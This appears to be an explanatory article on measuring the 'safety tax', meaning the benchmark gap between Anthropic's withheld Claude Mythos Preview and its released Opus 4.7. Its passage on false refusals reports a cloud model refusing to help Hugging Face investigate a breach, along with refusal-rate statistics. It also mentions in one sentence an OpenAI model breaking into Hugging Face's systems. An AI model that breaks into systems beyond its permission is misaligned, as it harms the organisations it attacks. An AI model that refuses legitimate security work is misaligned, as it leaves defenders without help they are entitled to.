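# The "safety tax" on benchmark scores when dangerous AI capabilities are withheld from release, and how to measure it

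## What is held back, and what "safety tax" means

A safety tax is the performance that an AI model loses through the measures its developer takes to make it safe. The term gained a new use in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American AI developers, began to withhold their strongest models, or some of those models' capabilities, from the general public. The main worry was the models' skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The public got weaker or more closely guarded versions. Developers often publish the scores of both versions side by side. Part of the difference between the scores may be a safety tax, but part may also come from differences in model size, training data and test conditions.

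### Reading a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes GPQA Diamond as a set of graduate-level science questions, SWE-bench Verified as a set of real software engineering tasks, and CyberGym as a measure of how reliably a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities in open-source programs. Developers gather such scores into comparison tables with a column for each model and a row for each benchmark.

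A model's score depends partly on the harness used to run it, which includes the software, the tools, the time limits and the budget of tokens (words or pieces of words). Details of the set-up can change a score more than the thing under study does. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) compared models with and without a prompt meant to make them helpful, honest and harmless. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, the formatting of the questions changed the results much more than the prompt did.

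The effort level, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, also matters. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, of June 2026, have five effort levels, from low to max, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Scores at max and medium effort come from different configurations, even if they are listed under the same model name.

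The gap between two benchmark scores can be correctly described in three ways. If one model scores 80% and another scores 60%, the second is 20 percentage points behind, but its score is 25 percent lower, because 20 is a quarter of 80. It also fails twice as many tasks, 40 in a hundred instead of 20. These descriptions sound very different, so it helps to choose one and use it throughout. Percentage points are the natural choice for gaps because they can be added together.

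### How developers withhold a capability

The withheld model is the model or configuration that a developer keeps from the general public or gives only to selected partners. The released model is the one the public can use. How closely the two are related depends on the method of withholding.

The bluntest method is to withhold the whole model. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to chosen companies and organizations for defensive security work. In February 2019, OpenAI had withheld the full, 1.5-billion-parameter version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. That May it began a "staged release" of larger and larger versions, and it released the full model in November, after the harms it feared had not appeared. For some years afterwards, according to The Decoder, the industry preferred to test models, add safeguards and then release them.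 Withholding models may now be back for good. According to an Axios report relayed in Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026), by November 2026 many employees at the two companies doubted that their internal models could ever be safely released.

A developer can also release a model after differential capability reduction, which is training meant to make the model worse in one dangerous domain while leaving the rest intact. The developer can do this with extra training late in the process, or by leaving material out of the training data from the start (papers on how to make a virus more contagious, say) so that the model never learns it. The web post *Opus 4.7 drops against backdrop of criticism* quotes Anthropic as saying that it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the cyber capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7 during training.

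A developer can also leave the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) unchanged and add a safety classifier, a separate system that detects requests in a guarded domain and stops the main model from answering them. The user then gets either a refusal or a fallback, which is an answer from a weaker model. Claude Fable 5, for example, hands sensitive requests to an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Behold Mythos!* describes Fable 5 as identical to the withheld Mythos 5 apart from its safeguards.

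These methods should affect benchmark scores differently. Releasing a different, smaller model to the public can lower every score. Weakening a model in one domain should mainly lower its scores in that domain, provided the training affects only what it was meant to. A classifier lowers scores only on benchmarks with requests that trigger it, and a mathematics test may contain none.

### From "alignment tax" to "safety tax"

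The older term is "alignment tax", where alignment means getting an AI system to do what people want. Wiktionary traces the term to an August 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Two years later, Askell and colleagues tested for this tax using their prompt. Small models did significantly worse on some evaluations with the prompt, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better.

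Most of the early measurements concern reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), treats performance lost through alignment as an "alignment tax" and reports that its researchers could undo most of the loss. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found "severe" taxes on small models and "alignment bonuses" on large ones. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports that DeepMind's dialogue model Sparrow had a negligible tax on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and none on TruthfulQA. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compared the scores of a single open model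 with 3 billion parameters before and after RLHF on common-sense questions, reading comprehension and translation from French.

So the tax was sometimes large, sometimes zero and sometimes negative. In each study, the researchers had versions of the model with and without the intervention, and ran both.

"Safety tax" began as a looser synonym. The page GreaterWrong's *Alignment tax* lists a post from October 2024 with the phrase in its title. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, then gave it a narrow technical sense: the reasoning accuracy that a reasoning model, one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers, loses when it goes through safety training. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, turned this into a formula:

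safety tax = max(0, score before safety training − score after safety training)

The max sets the tax to zero when nothing is lost, which hides any bonus. Dropping the max and keeping the sign seems better, because the early studies often found bonuses.

Papers don't yet agree on what "safety tax" means. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts the difficulty of implementing a safety technique as part of its tax, along with the lost capability. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) leaves "Safety Tax" to the reasoning literature and calls its own, wider measure of lost usefulness "Safety Cost". The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a family of trade-offs and warns against assuming that a loss is unavoidable. Papers also use different baselines. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) measures the loss from the score of the pre-trained model, before any tuning, while Sun and colleagues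 measure it from the score of a finished reasoning model. The two baselines can give quite different results for the same product, because tuning also teaches a model to follow instructions, which can raise its scores.

Outside the research papers, some writers apply the word "tax" to any gap between a withheld and a released model. Everhem's *Safety is the New Stagnation* puts "Safety Tax" in a heading of its attack on Opus 4.7, which it compares unfavourably with Mythos. A personal newsletter, *Anthropic Didn’t Release a Better Model Because It Got Too Good*, cites the same two models as proof of an alignment tax, arguing that without a trade-off the most capable model would also be the most aligned. By Anthropic's account, Mythos Preview is both. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.7, it described Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had trained and conceded that Opus 4.7 does not match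 Mythos Preview's performance, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). If this pair is evidence of anything about alignment and capability, it is evidence against a trade-off.

### Splitting the observed gap

The observed gap is the withheld model's score minus the released model's score on the same benchmark, in percentage points. The safety tax is the part of that gap that safety measures caused. It equals the score the released model would have had without those measures, minus its actual score. The rest of the gap is the remainder.

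observed gap = safety tax + all other differences

The other differences include the size of the models, their training data, the computing power spent on them, the harness and effort level, and the date at which each was finished or tested. With W for the withheld model's score, R for the released model's and C for the score that the released model would have had without its safety measures, the equation reads

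W − R = (C − R) + (W − C)

which is true whatever C is. That is the difficulty. Take the invented scores again, 80 for the withheld model and 60 for the released one. The gap is 20 points. If the released model would have scored 62 without its safety measures, the tax is 2 points and the other 18 come from its being, for instance, a smaller model. If it would have scored 78, the tax is 18 points. If it would have scored 59, the safety training helped a little, and the tax is minus 1. The published table is the same in all three cases.

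C is a counterfactual, a score for a model that the developer may never have built. For Opus 4.7, it would be the score from the same training run without the attempt to limit the model's cyber skills, and nobody has published one. Researchers who work with open models can measure C themselves. *Who Pays More for Safety?* gives an example of why they need it. If a model gives worse answers in one language than in another, safety training may be the cause, or the model may already have been weaker in that language, and only a comparison with an unaligned version can distinguish the two. Two systems that differ only in the safety measure under study are a matched pair. When they are tested under the same conditions, W equals C apart from test noise, and the whole gap is tax. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are closer to being a matched pair than any other products of 2026.

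Where no matched pair exists, a rougher number can still be of some use. The share of gain kept compares both models with their predecessor:

share of gain kept = (released − predecessor) / (withheld − predecessor)

If the predecessor scored 50 in the invented example, the released model kept a third of the gain, or 10 of 30 points. The cause can't be inferred from one such fraction. But if a released model keeps most of the gain on coding and science rows and almost none on cyber rows, deliberate weakening becomes a more plausible explanation than size alone, although a bigger model might also happen to gain more in cyber than elsewhere.

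If the stronger model is withheld for safety reasons, the public has in a sense lost all 20 points to safety. But that loss comes from a decision about release, and measuring it requires estimating what the developer would otherwise have sold, when, and for how much. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview for its partners at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, according to The Decoder, so many people might have kept using a cheaper model anyway. Measuring that loss also doesn't help a developer find out whether a particular safeguard makes a model less capable.

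### Prices that a score can miss

In his post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI, distinguished performance taxes from development taxes and time-to-deployment taxes. Development taxes cover researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who give feedback. His rough guess for InstructGPT was 5 to 20% of GPT-3's development cost. Time-to-deployment taxes are the time needed to make a pre-trained model fit to release, which he put at about nine months for GPT-3. He also proposed measuring performance taxes in computing power. If the aligned model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match the unaligned model, the tax is 100%. A benchmark table would show no gap in that case unless it also listed the cost per task.

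A row of benchmark scores does not show delays in release either. The public could not use Fable 5 from 12 June 2026, when the US government restricted it three days after its release, until 1 July, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton estimated the lag at Anthropic more generally. He found that from late February to late September 2026 the company's internal models were ahead of its public ones by about 5 points on average on AECI, an index of general capability. The estimate is one person's reading of a chart by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and index points do not convert into percentage points on any one benchmark.

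False refusals, where a safeguard blocks a harmless request, affect a benchmark score only if the benchmark includes such requests. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, describes their effect on security teams. After an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, and the model refused. The staff lost time switching to an open model, GLM-5.2. Bianco, who writes for Cisco Talos, part of a company that sells security products, does not measure how much. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) took a more systematic approach. It introduced an index that rates models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so a model should not be able to top the list by refusing every request.

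## Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7: the gap on each benchmark

### What Anthropic withheld and what it released

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, on 7 April 2026. Its staff had been using an early version since 24 February. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the model's skill at cybersecurity as the main reason for withholding it. In testing, Mythos Preview had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, which is as useful to attackers as to the people who repair software. The decision was discretionary and, according to a footnote in the card, did not stem from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's written rules for handling dangerous models.

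Access went to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and says that more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It used classifiers to monitor the partners' requests for misuse but not to block them, so that defenders could work freely. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company extended the programme to about 150 more organizations on 2 June. By then the original partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

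Anthropic then released Opus 4.7 to the public on 16 April. It was priced the same as Opus 4.6, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, which was a fifth of what partners paid for Mythos Preview. Anthropic used Opus 4.7 to try out new safeguards that detect and block high-risk cyber requests, and hoped that what it learned would help it later release models of Mythos's class more widely. Security professionals with a legitimate need could apply to a verification programme. Anthropic had also tried to limit Opus 4.7's cyber skills in training, so the gaps between the two models' scores have several causes.

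### The scores of the three models

Anthropic's launch chart for Opus 4.7 compares it with Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and two competitors. The website Digital Applied transcribed the chart's twelve rows. LLM Stats' *Model Comparison* has the same scores for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview on five of those rows, and adds the Mythos Preview score on a sixth, MMMLU. Together, these sources give scores for all three Claude models on ten benchmarks.

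Three of the ten benchmarks test programming. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems that human engineers have confirmed are solvable. SWE-bench Pro has harder problems that require larger changes across several files. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a terminal. CyberGym, the only cybersecurity test in the chart, tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 vulnerabilities, each from a general description.

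The other benchmarks are more varied. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the open web, and OSWorld-Verified tests whether it can operate a desktop computer. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very difficult questions from many fields, and the scores here are for models with search and programming tools. GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions. CharXiv Reasoning tests whether a model can read charts from scientific papers, again with tools, and MMMLU tests knowledge of 57 academic subjects in 14 languages other than English.

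Four measures of the difference between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview can be worked out from these scores. With W and R again for the withheld and released models' scores, and P for the predecessor's, they are:

- point gap = W − R
- relative loss = (W − R) / W
- error ratio = (100 − R) / (100 − W), the number of tasks the released model fails for every one that the withheld model fails
- share of gain kept = (R − P) / (W − P)

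On SWE-bench Pro, for example, Mythos Preview scores 77.8% and Opus 4.7 scores 64.3%, so the point gap is 13.5. The relative loss is 13.5 / 77.8, or 17.4%. Opus 4.7 fails 35.7% of the problems and Mythos Preview fails 22.2%, so the error ratio is 1.6. Opus 4.7 scores 10.9 points higher than Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview scores 24.4 points higher than Opus 4.6, so Opus 4.7's share of Mythos Preview's gain is 45%.

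| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview | Point gap | Relative loss | Error ratio | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4 | 64.3 | 77.8 | 13.5 | 17.4% | 1.6 | 45% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.4 | 69.4 | 82.0 | 12.6 | 15.4% | 1.7 | 24% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (tools) | 53.3 | 54.7 | 64.7 | 10.0 | 15.5% | 1.3 | 12% |
| CyberGym | 73.8 (revised) | 73.1 | 83.1 | 10.0 | 12.0% | 1.6 | −8% |
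| BrowseComp | 83.7 | 79.3 | 86.9 | 7.6 | 8.7% | 1.6 | −138% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8 | 87.6 | 93.9 | 6.3 | 6.7% | 2.0 | 52% |
| CharXiv Reasoning (tools) | 84.7 | 91.0 | 93.2 | 2.2 | 2.4% | 1.3 | 74% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 72.7 | 78.0 | 79.6 | 1.6 | 2.0% | 1.1 | 77% |
| MMMLU | 91.1 | 91.5 | 92.7 | 1.2 | 1.3% | 1.2 | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.3 | 94.2 | 94.6 | 0.4 | 0.4% | 1.1 | 88% |

All the Claude scores come from Anthropic, and R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) cautions that nobody had independently verified the Mythos Preview scores. Some of the Claude scores also changed within nine days. The Mythos Preview card of 7 April gives Opus 4.6 a score of 78.9 on CharXiv with tools, while the chart of 16 April gives 84.7. With the older figure, Opus 4.7 would have kept 85% of the gain instead of 74%. A change in marking may explain the difference, since Anthropic notes in the card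 that Opus 4.6's CharXiv score drops noticeably if the model marking the answers also sees the reasoning behind them. Opus 4.6's score also rose from 53.1 to 53.3 on Humanity's Last Exam and from 66.6 to 73.8 on CyberGym.

A model may also have seen the answers in training. The SWE-bench problems come from public code, and Anthropic found signs of memorization in the Verified, Pro and Multilingual versions. In one case, Mythos Preview's solution contained the same helper functions as the official one. Anthropic had another Claude model rate how likely each solution was to come from memory, then rescored the models without the suspect problems, which made up 8 to 15% of each benchmark at the company's reference setting. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points, which is small compared with its 24.4-point lead on SWE-bench Pro. But 3.5 points is more than half of the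 6.3-point gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's launch notes for Opus 4.7 report the same check only against Opus 4.6.

### How the four measures reorder the rows

Which benchmark has the biggest gap depends on the measure. SWE-bench Pro has the largest point gap and the largest relative loss. SWE-bench Verified has the largest error ratio but only the sixth-largest point gap. Opus 4.7 keeps the smallest share of the gain on BrowseComp. Humanity's Last Exam changes rank the most between measures, with the second-largest relative loss of the ten rows but only the seventh-largest error ratio.

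The point gap between the two models is larger on SWE-bench Pro, but the ratio of their errors is larger on SWE-bench Verified. Of the 731 problems in SWE-bench Pro, Mythos Preview fails about 162 and Opus 4.7 about 261, or 1.6 times as many. Of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, Mythos Preview fails about 30 and Opus 4.7 about 62, or twice as many. Someone who checks every result will mostly notice the point gap, while someone who lets the model work unsupervised and has to deal with the consequences of each mistake has more reason to care about the error ratio.

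Relative loss ranks the benchmarks in this table in almost the same order as the point gap, because the Mythos Preview scores all lie between 65 and 95. When scores are low, the same point gap produces a much larger relative loss. On CyScenarioBench, a test of long cyber operations, Mythos Preview scored 29.2% and Opus 4.8, the public model that came after Opus 4.7, scored 16.6%. That 12.6-point gap is the same as the one on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in the table, but the relative loss is higher (43% instead of 15%) and the error ratio is lower (1.2 instead of 1.7).

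A negative share of gain kept means that the newly released model scored below the one the public already had. Opus 4.7 scored 0.7 points below the revised score for Opus 4.6 on CyberGym and 4.4 points below Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp. The BrowseComp share is as low as −138% mainly because the denominator is small, as Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6 there by only 3.2 points. The share on MMMLU is even more sensitive to small score changes. One more point for Opus 4.7 would have raised it from 25% to 88%, while one more point on SWE-bench Pro would have raised the share there by only 4 percentage points.

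### Why the rows disagree

Several of the gaps are small because the models score close to the benchmark's ceiling. On GPQA Diamond, Opus 4.7 scored 94.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.3, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 94.4 and Mythos Preview 94.6. The gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview is less than one question out of 198. When the best models from three companies score this closely, the test has probably stopped distinguishing between them. Opus 4.7's 88% share of the gain is therefore weak evidence that it is nearly as good at science as Mythos Preview, because the test left almost no room for a better model to score higher.

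The true ceiling can also be lower than 100%, because some tasks have faulty instructions or wrong answers. Suppose that only c percent of the tasks are solvable. The error ratio on the solvable ones is then

error ratio = (c − R) / (c − W)

which grows quickly as the withheld model's score approaches c. For SWE-bench Verified the ratio is 2.0 if every problem is solvable, 3.0 if 97% are and 6.7 if 95% are. So the row with the largest error ratio is also the one whose error ratio depends most on an assumption about the benchmark. Relative loss and share of gain kept don't have this problem. Dividing all three scores by c leaves both of them unchanged, and the point gap only grows a little.

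A model can go on improving near a ceiling in ways that the score doesn't capture. With its search tools, Anthropic considers BrowseComp close to saturation, meaning that there is little left to gain. Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6 by those 3.2 points while using 226,000 tokens per task instead of 1.11 million, about a fifth as many. Most of the progress was in the cost of an answer, and none of the four measures includes cost. (The ceiling can't be quite that near, though, as a version of GPT-5.4 scored 89.3 in the launch chart, above Mythos Preview.)

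BrowseComp also has something like a floor, because a model may have memorized some of the answers. Mythos Preview got 24.0% of the questions right without tools or a reasoning step before the answer, though in some attempts it worked through the problem at length in its response. Among the short attempts, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers the better upper limit on how much the model had memorized. If both models knew 15.1% of the answers beforehand, which is a guess for Opus 4.7, the relative loss on the remaining questions would be 10.6% instead of 8.7%.

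Task length can change the gap between two models even when their accuracy on each step stays the same. For example, if a single wrong step ruins a task, a hypothetical model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 0.99ⁿ chance of finishing a task with n steps. One that gets each step right 98% of the time has a 0.98ⁿ chance.

| Steps in the task | Better model | Weaker model | Point gap | Error ratio |
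|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.1% | 90.4% | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 60.5% | 36.4% | 24.1 | 1.6 |
| 200 | 13.4% | 1.8% | 11.6 | 1.1 |

Going from 5 steps to 50 makes the point gap five times as large and lowers the error ratio from 2.0 to 1.6. The error ratios on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro are also 2.0 and 1.6, and the point gap is also larger on Pro. The calculation is rough because real models can notice and correct their mistakes, but it shows that the two SWE-bench results could differ in this way even if Anthropic held back nothing on one benchmark that it allowed on the other. Point gaps tend to be widest on tasks of medium difficulty, and at 200 steps the gap shrinks again because both models fail most of the time.

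Time limits have a similar effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where some tasks stop before a slow, thorough model has finished. When Anthropic reran Mythos Preview with corrected tasks and four-hour limits, roughly four times the usual, its score rose from 82.0 to 92.1. This gain of about 10 points came from the changed conditions alone and is nearly as large as the 12.6-point gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. GPT-5.4 gained only 7 points under the same conditions, from 68.3 to 75.3, so longer limits can widen a gap as well as raise scores. The original comparison between the two Claude models was also unequal, because Mythos Preview ran at maximum effort while Opus 4.7, according to Anthropic, had its reasoning switched off.

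A benchmark's closeness to cybersecurity seems to affect the gap, but not consistently. If Anthropic held back cyber skills and little else, CyberGym should stand out, but its 10.0-point gap ties with Humanity's Last Exam and is smaller than the gaps on two ordinary programming tests. CyberGym differs from most of the table only in the share of gain kept, and BrowseComp, which has nothing to do with hacking, does far worse on that measure. The programming tests may not be a clean comparison, though. Anthropic calls Mythos Preview's strength in cybersecurity a direct result of its broader skill with code, and a model that is worse at understanding software would presumably be worse at both. Three of the four benchmarks with small gaps, GPQA Diamond, MMMLU and CharXiv, are far from cybersecurity, but Mythos Preview scores above 92 on each, which leaves little room for a gap. On the fourth,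 OSWorld-Verified, Mythos Preview's score of 79.6 leaves plenty of room, and Opus 4.7 still came within 1.6 points.

The rows without a full set of scores could change the picture considerably. Anthropic's chart has no Mythos Preview score for MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, or for Finance Agent. Opus 4.7 improved on Opus 4.6 by 1.5 and 4.3 points there. In the other direction, the Mythos Preview card covers benchmarks that the launch chart leaves out, and some of them show the largest improvements of all over Opus 4.6:

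- On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest that took place after the end of the model's training data, Mythos Preview scored 97.6% and Opus 4.6 42.3%.
- On GraphWalks, which requires tracing connections through a very long text, the scores were 80.0% and 38.7%.
- On SWE-bench Multimodal, with programming problems that include screenshots and design sketches, they were 59.0% and 27.1%.

These gains are 55, 41 and 32 points, while the largest in the ten-row table is 24. Opus 4.7 might have kept most of them or very little. The only hint is that, according to All Things How's summary of the Opus 4.7 system card, the model is worse than Opus 4.6 at retrieving several pieces of information from a long text, a task related to GraphWalks but different from it.

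An average over the rows is therefore suspect. The mean gap in the ten-row table is 6.5 points and the median is 7.0, but both depend on which benchmarks Anthropic chose for its chart. R&D World used the fuller set of results in the Mythos Preview card and found a median lead of 13.1 points over the best listed competitor on the 17 of 18 rows where Mythos Preview was ahead. Part of the difference between the two medians comes from weaker competitors, since Opus 4.7 did not exist yet, and part comes from the choice of rows.

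### A wider set of cyber benchmarks

CyberGym alone is weak evidence about the cyber skills that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI on 11 June 2026, makes a broader comparison. It combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index, using a method Epoch AI had developed to measure general capability, and plots the models' index values over time. Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), so at the earlier pace a model this strong would have arrived around November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some people considered its equal, is about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

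The two intervals overlap, so the lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain than the point estimates suggest. The seven months measure the distance to a trend, not to Opus 4.7, so they can't be converted into an observed gap in points. They do show that the table probably understates Mythos Preview's cyber advantage. Epoch AI found that much of the jump comes from newer tests on which higher scores are still possible, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and from simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack. CyberGym contributes little because Mythos Preview is already close to the maximum score. Epoch estimates that about 5% of CyberGym's tasks are described too vaguely to solve and caps the benchmark at 95%, although it suspects the real limit is lower. With the 95% cap, the error ratio between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview rises from 1.6 to 1.8. Cybench, an older set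 of security puzzles, is no use for measuring the advantage, because Mythos Preview solved every puzzle Anthropic tried on all ten attempts.

Some of the confusion about GPT-5.5 arose because outside testers had worked with two versions of Mythos Preview, one from partway through its development and the one the Glasswing partners received in April. The earlier version was about as good as GPT-5.5. The April version was much stronger, but scores on several of the tests used for the first comparisons were too close to the maximum to show it.

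Epoch separates two cyber capabilities, finding a vulnerability in software and developing an exploit that takes advantage of it. Most of the fifteen benchmarks measure exploit development, and there the advance is clear. Anthropic had seen the same advance in a test with the web browser Firefox. It gave its models a set of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in a since-repaired version of the browser, and asked them to turn these into working exploits in a simplified copy with some of its defences removed. Opus 4.6 could exploit only one flaw, and did so unreliably, while Mythos Preview exploited four. Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws, but it stayed ahead of the older models when Anthropic removed them.

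The evidence is much weaker for finding vulnerabilities, partly because top models already score near the maximum on every benchmark for finding them in source code. Epoch looked instead at public records of serious flaws in the software of 21 notable organizations. The number of these records was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But the partners had up to $100 million in credits to spend on searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognize several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic showcased.

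The closest thing to a fair test may be curl, a data-transfer program whose code is among the most heavily checked in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly already gone over it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. This one test can't settle the question, since there may have been little left to find. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was more enthusiastic and rated the model on par with elite security researchers. Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview is very good at finding vulnerabilities but that its predecessors were too. Mythos Preview's advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious, since a model that can build an exploit can also check whether a suspected flaw is real.

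## How much of the Opus 4.7 gap can be put down to safety measures

### What Anthropic disclosed about the training

In its launch post for Opus 4.7, Anthropic said only that it had "experimented with" reducing the model's cyber capabilities during training. The experiment may have had a large effect, a small one or none.

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card 中文版* (2026), a Chinese translation of the model's system card, rates the model's cyber skills as roughly similar to those of Opus 4.6, a little better on some tests and a little worse on others. It adds that Anthropic expected this result because of what it had tried in training. But the cyber section doesn't describe the method or estimate its effect, and it includes no ablation, a test of the same model trained without that measure.

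Opus 4.7's misuse classifiers could also have lowered its scores if Anthropic left them on during testing. By default they block requests for things like computer worms and working exploits, but not requests to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic doesn't specify in the card's cyber section whether they were on. The card's general rule is that results come from the final model with its safeguards unless otherwise stated. Those safeguards might include the classifiers or only the behaviour trained into the model.

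The classifiers were probably off when Anthropic tested Opus 4.7. Anthropic's Firefox test requires working exploits, which the classifiers should block, yet Opus 4.7 gained partial control about twice as often as Opus 4.6. That would be odd if a classifier had kept interrupting it. Anthropic (2026) removed the ambiguity in the card for the next model, Opus 4.8, by stating that it compared the two models' cyber skills without safeguards.

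A model can also refuse a task without any classifier, and CyberGym counts a refusal as a failure. But Opus 4.7 seems less inclined to refuse than Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's tests, it refused 0.28% of harmless requests, compared with 0.71% for Opus 4.6. When a user preparing a conference talk asked for a harmless script that looks like malware, Opus 4.6 refused and Opus 4.7 wrote it. Extra refusals are therefore unlikely to explain the flat CyberGym score, although Anthropic doesn't report how often either model refused during the cyber tests.

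### Deliberate weakening or a smaller model?

The main evidence for deliberate weakening is the contrast between Opus 4.7's results in cybersecurity and in ordinary programming. It scored 10.9 points higher than Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro and 6.8 points higher on SWE-bench Verified. On CyberGym, where a model also has to understand unfamiliar code, it scored 0.7 points lower. Something seems to have kept the programming gains from carrying over to cybersecurity, and Anthropic had been trying to prevent that carryover.

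An outside test supports the same conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether an early version of Opus 4.7 could break into a simulated company network step by step. According to the institute's statement in Anthropic's card, Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. Neither Opus 4.6 nor Opus 4.7 did, but Opus 4.6 completed more steps. Opus 4.7's best attempt covered about five hours of human expert work, out of more than ten for the whole network. The institute regards this as a lower bound, since a bigger token budget or more attempts might have produced a full break-in.

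Much of the press treated the weakening as fact. The Decoder reported that Anthropic "deliberately throttles" the model's cyber capabilities, ITPro wrote that the company had "actively toned down" those capabilities, and gentic.news' *Anthropic Opus 4.7* said the company had confirmed constraining them on purpose. All three go further than Anthropic's own wording. The blogger thinkingaides is more careful, writing in *Patching Bench* that the slightly lower CyberGym score "modestly suggests the suppression did something real".

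The drop may not support even that conclusion. The 0.7-point difference is about 11 tasks out of 1,507, and each model gets only one attempt per task. If the tasks are independent, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.1 points. Anthropic considers the difference negligible, but the lack of improvement still needs explaining.

The rival explanation is that Opus 4.7 is a smaller, cheaper model that would score lower than Mythos Preview even without the safety measures. Anthropic hasn't published the size of either model. Partners paid five times as much per token for Mythos Preview, though price is only a rough guide to size. Anthropic also describes Opus 4.7 as "less broadly capable", without limiting this to cybersecurity.

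Anthropic's general capability index, AECI, supports this explanation. The company fitted a trend line to its best models up to Opus 4.6, which rose by about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 is about 1.0 point above the line and Mythos Preview about 5.8. The 4.8-point difference equals roughly four months of progress, though the error range for Opus 4.7 alone is nearly 7 points wide. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi concludes that Opus 4.7 is an ordinary upgrade and that Mythos Preview is above the trend because of its extra size, which would explain the gap without any safety measure.

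Some of the largest gaps are also far from cybersecurity. Anthropic's card has Opus 4.7's scores on the three benchmarks where Mythos Preview had improved most on Opus 4.6, all of them missing from the launch chart:

- On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Opus 4.7 scored 69.3%, which is 28.3 points behind Mythos Preview.
- On SWE-bench Multimodal it scored 34.5%, 24.5 points behind.
- On the GraphWalks task of searching outwards from a starting point in a very long text, it scored 58.6%, 21.4 points behind.

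Each of these gaps is more than twice the 10.0-point gap on CyberGym. Part of the olympiad gap arises because Opus 4.7 ran at medium effort there. Still, none of the safety measures Anthropic has announced should make a model worse at mathematical proofs.

Both explanations could be true, because a smaller model can also have had its cyber skills reduced. Size explains why Opus 4.7 trails on almost every benchmark, but less easily why the CyberGym score stayed flat while the programming scores rose.

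### Other causes of the gap

Size aside, the two models and their tests differ in several ways that have nothing to do with safety, or might not.

Training data is the hardest of these to assess. Anthropic describes the data for Opus 4.7 only in general terms, as public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. If Mythos Preview was trained on more security material, that would widen the cyber gap. The difference would count as a safety tax only if Anthropic had left such material out of Opus 4.7's data to reduce its cyber capability.

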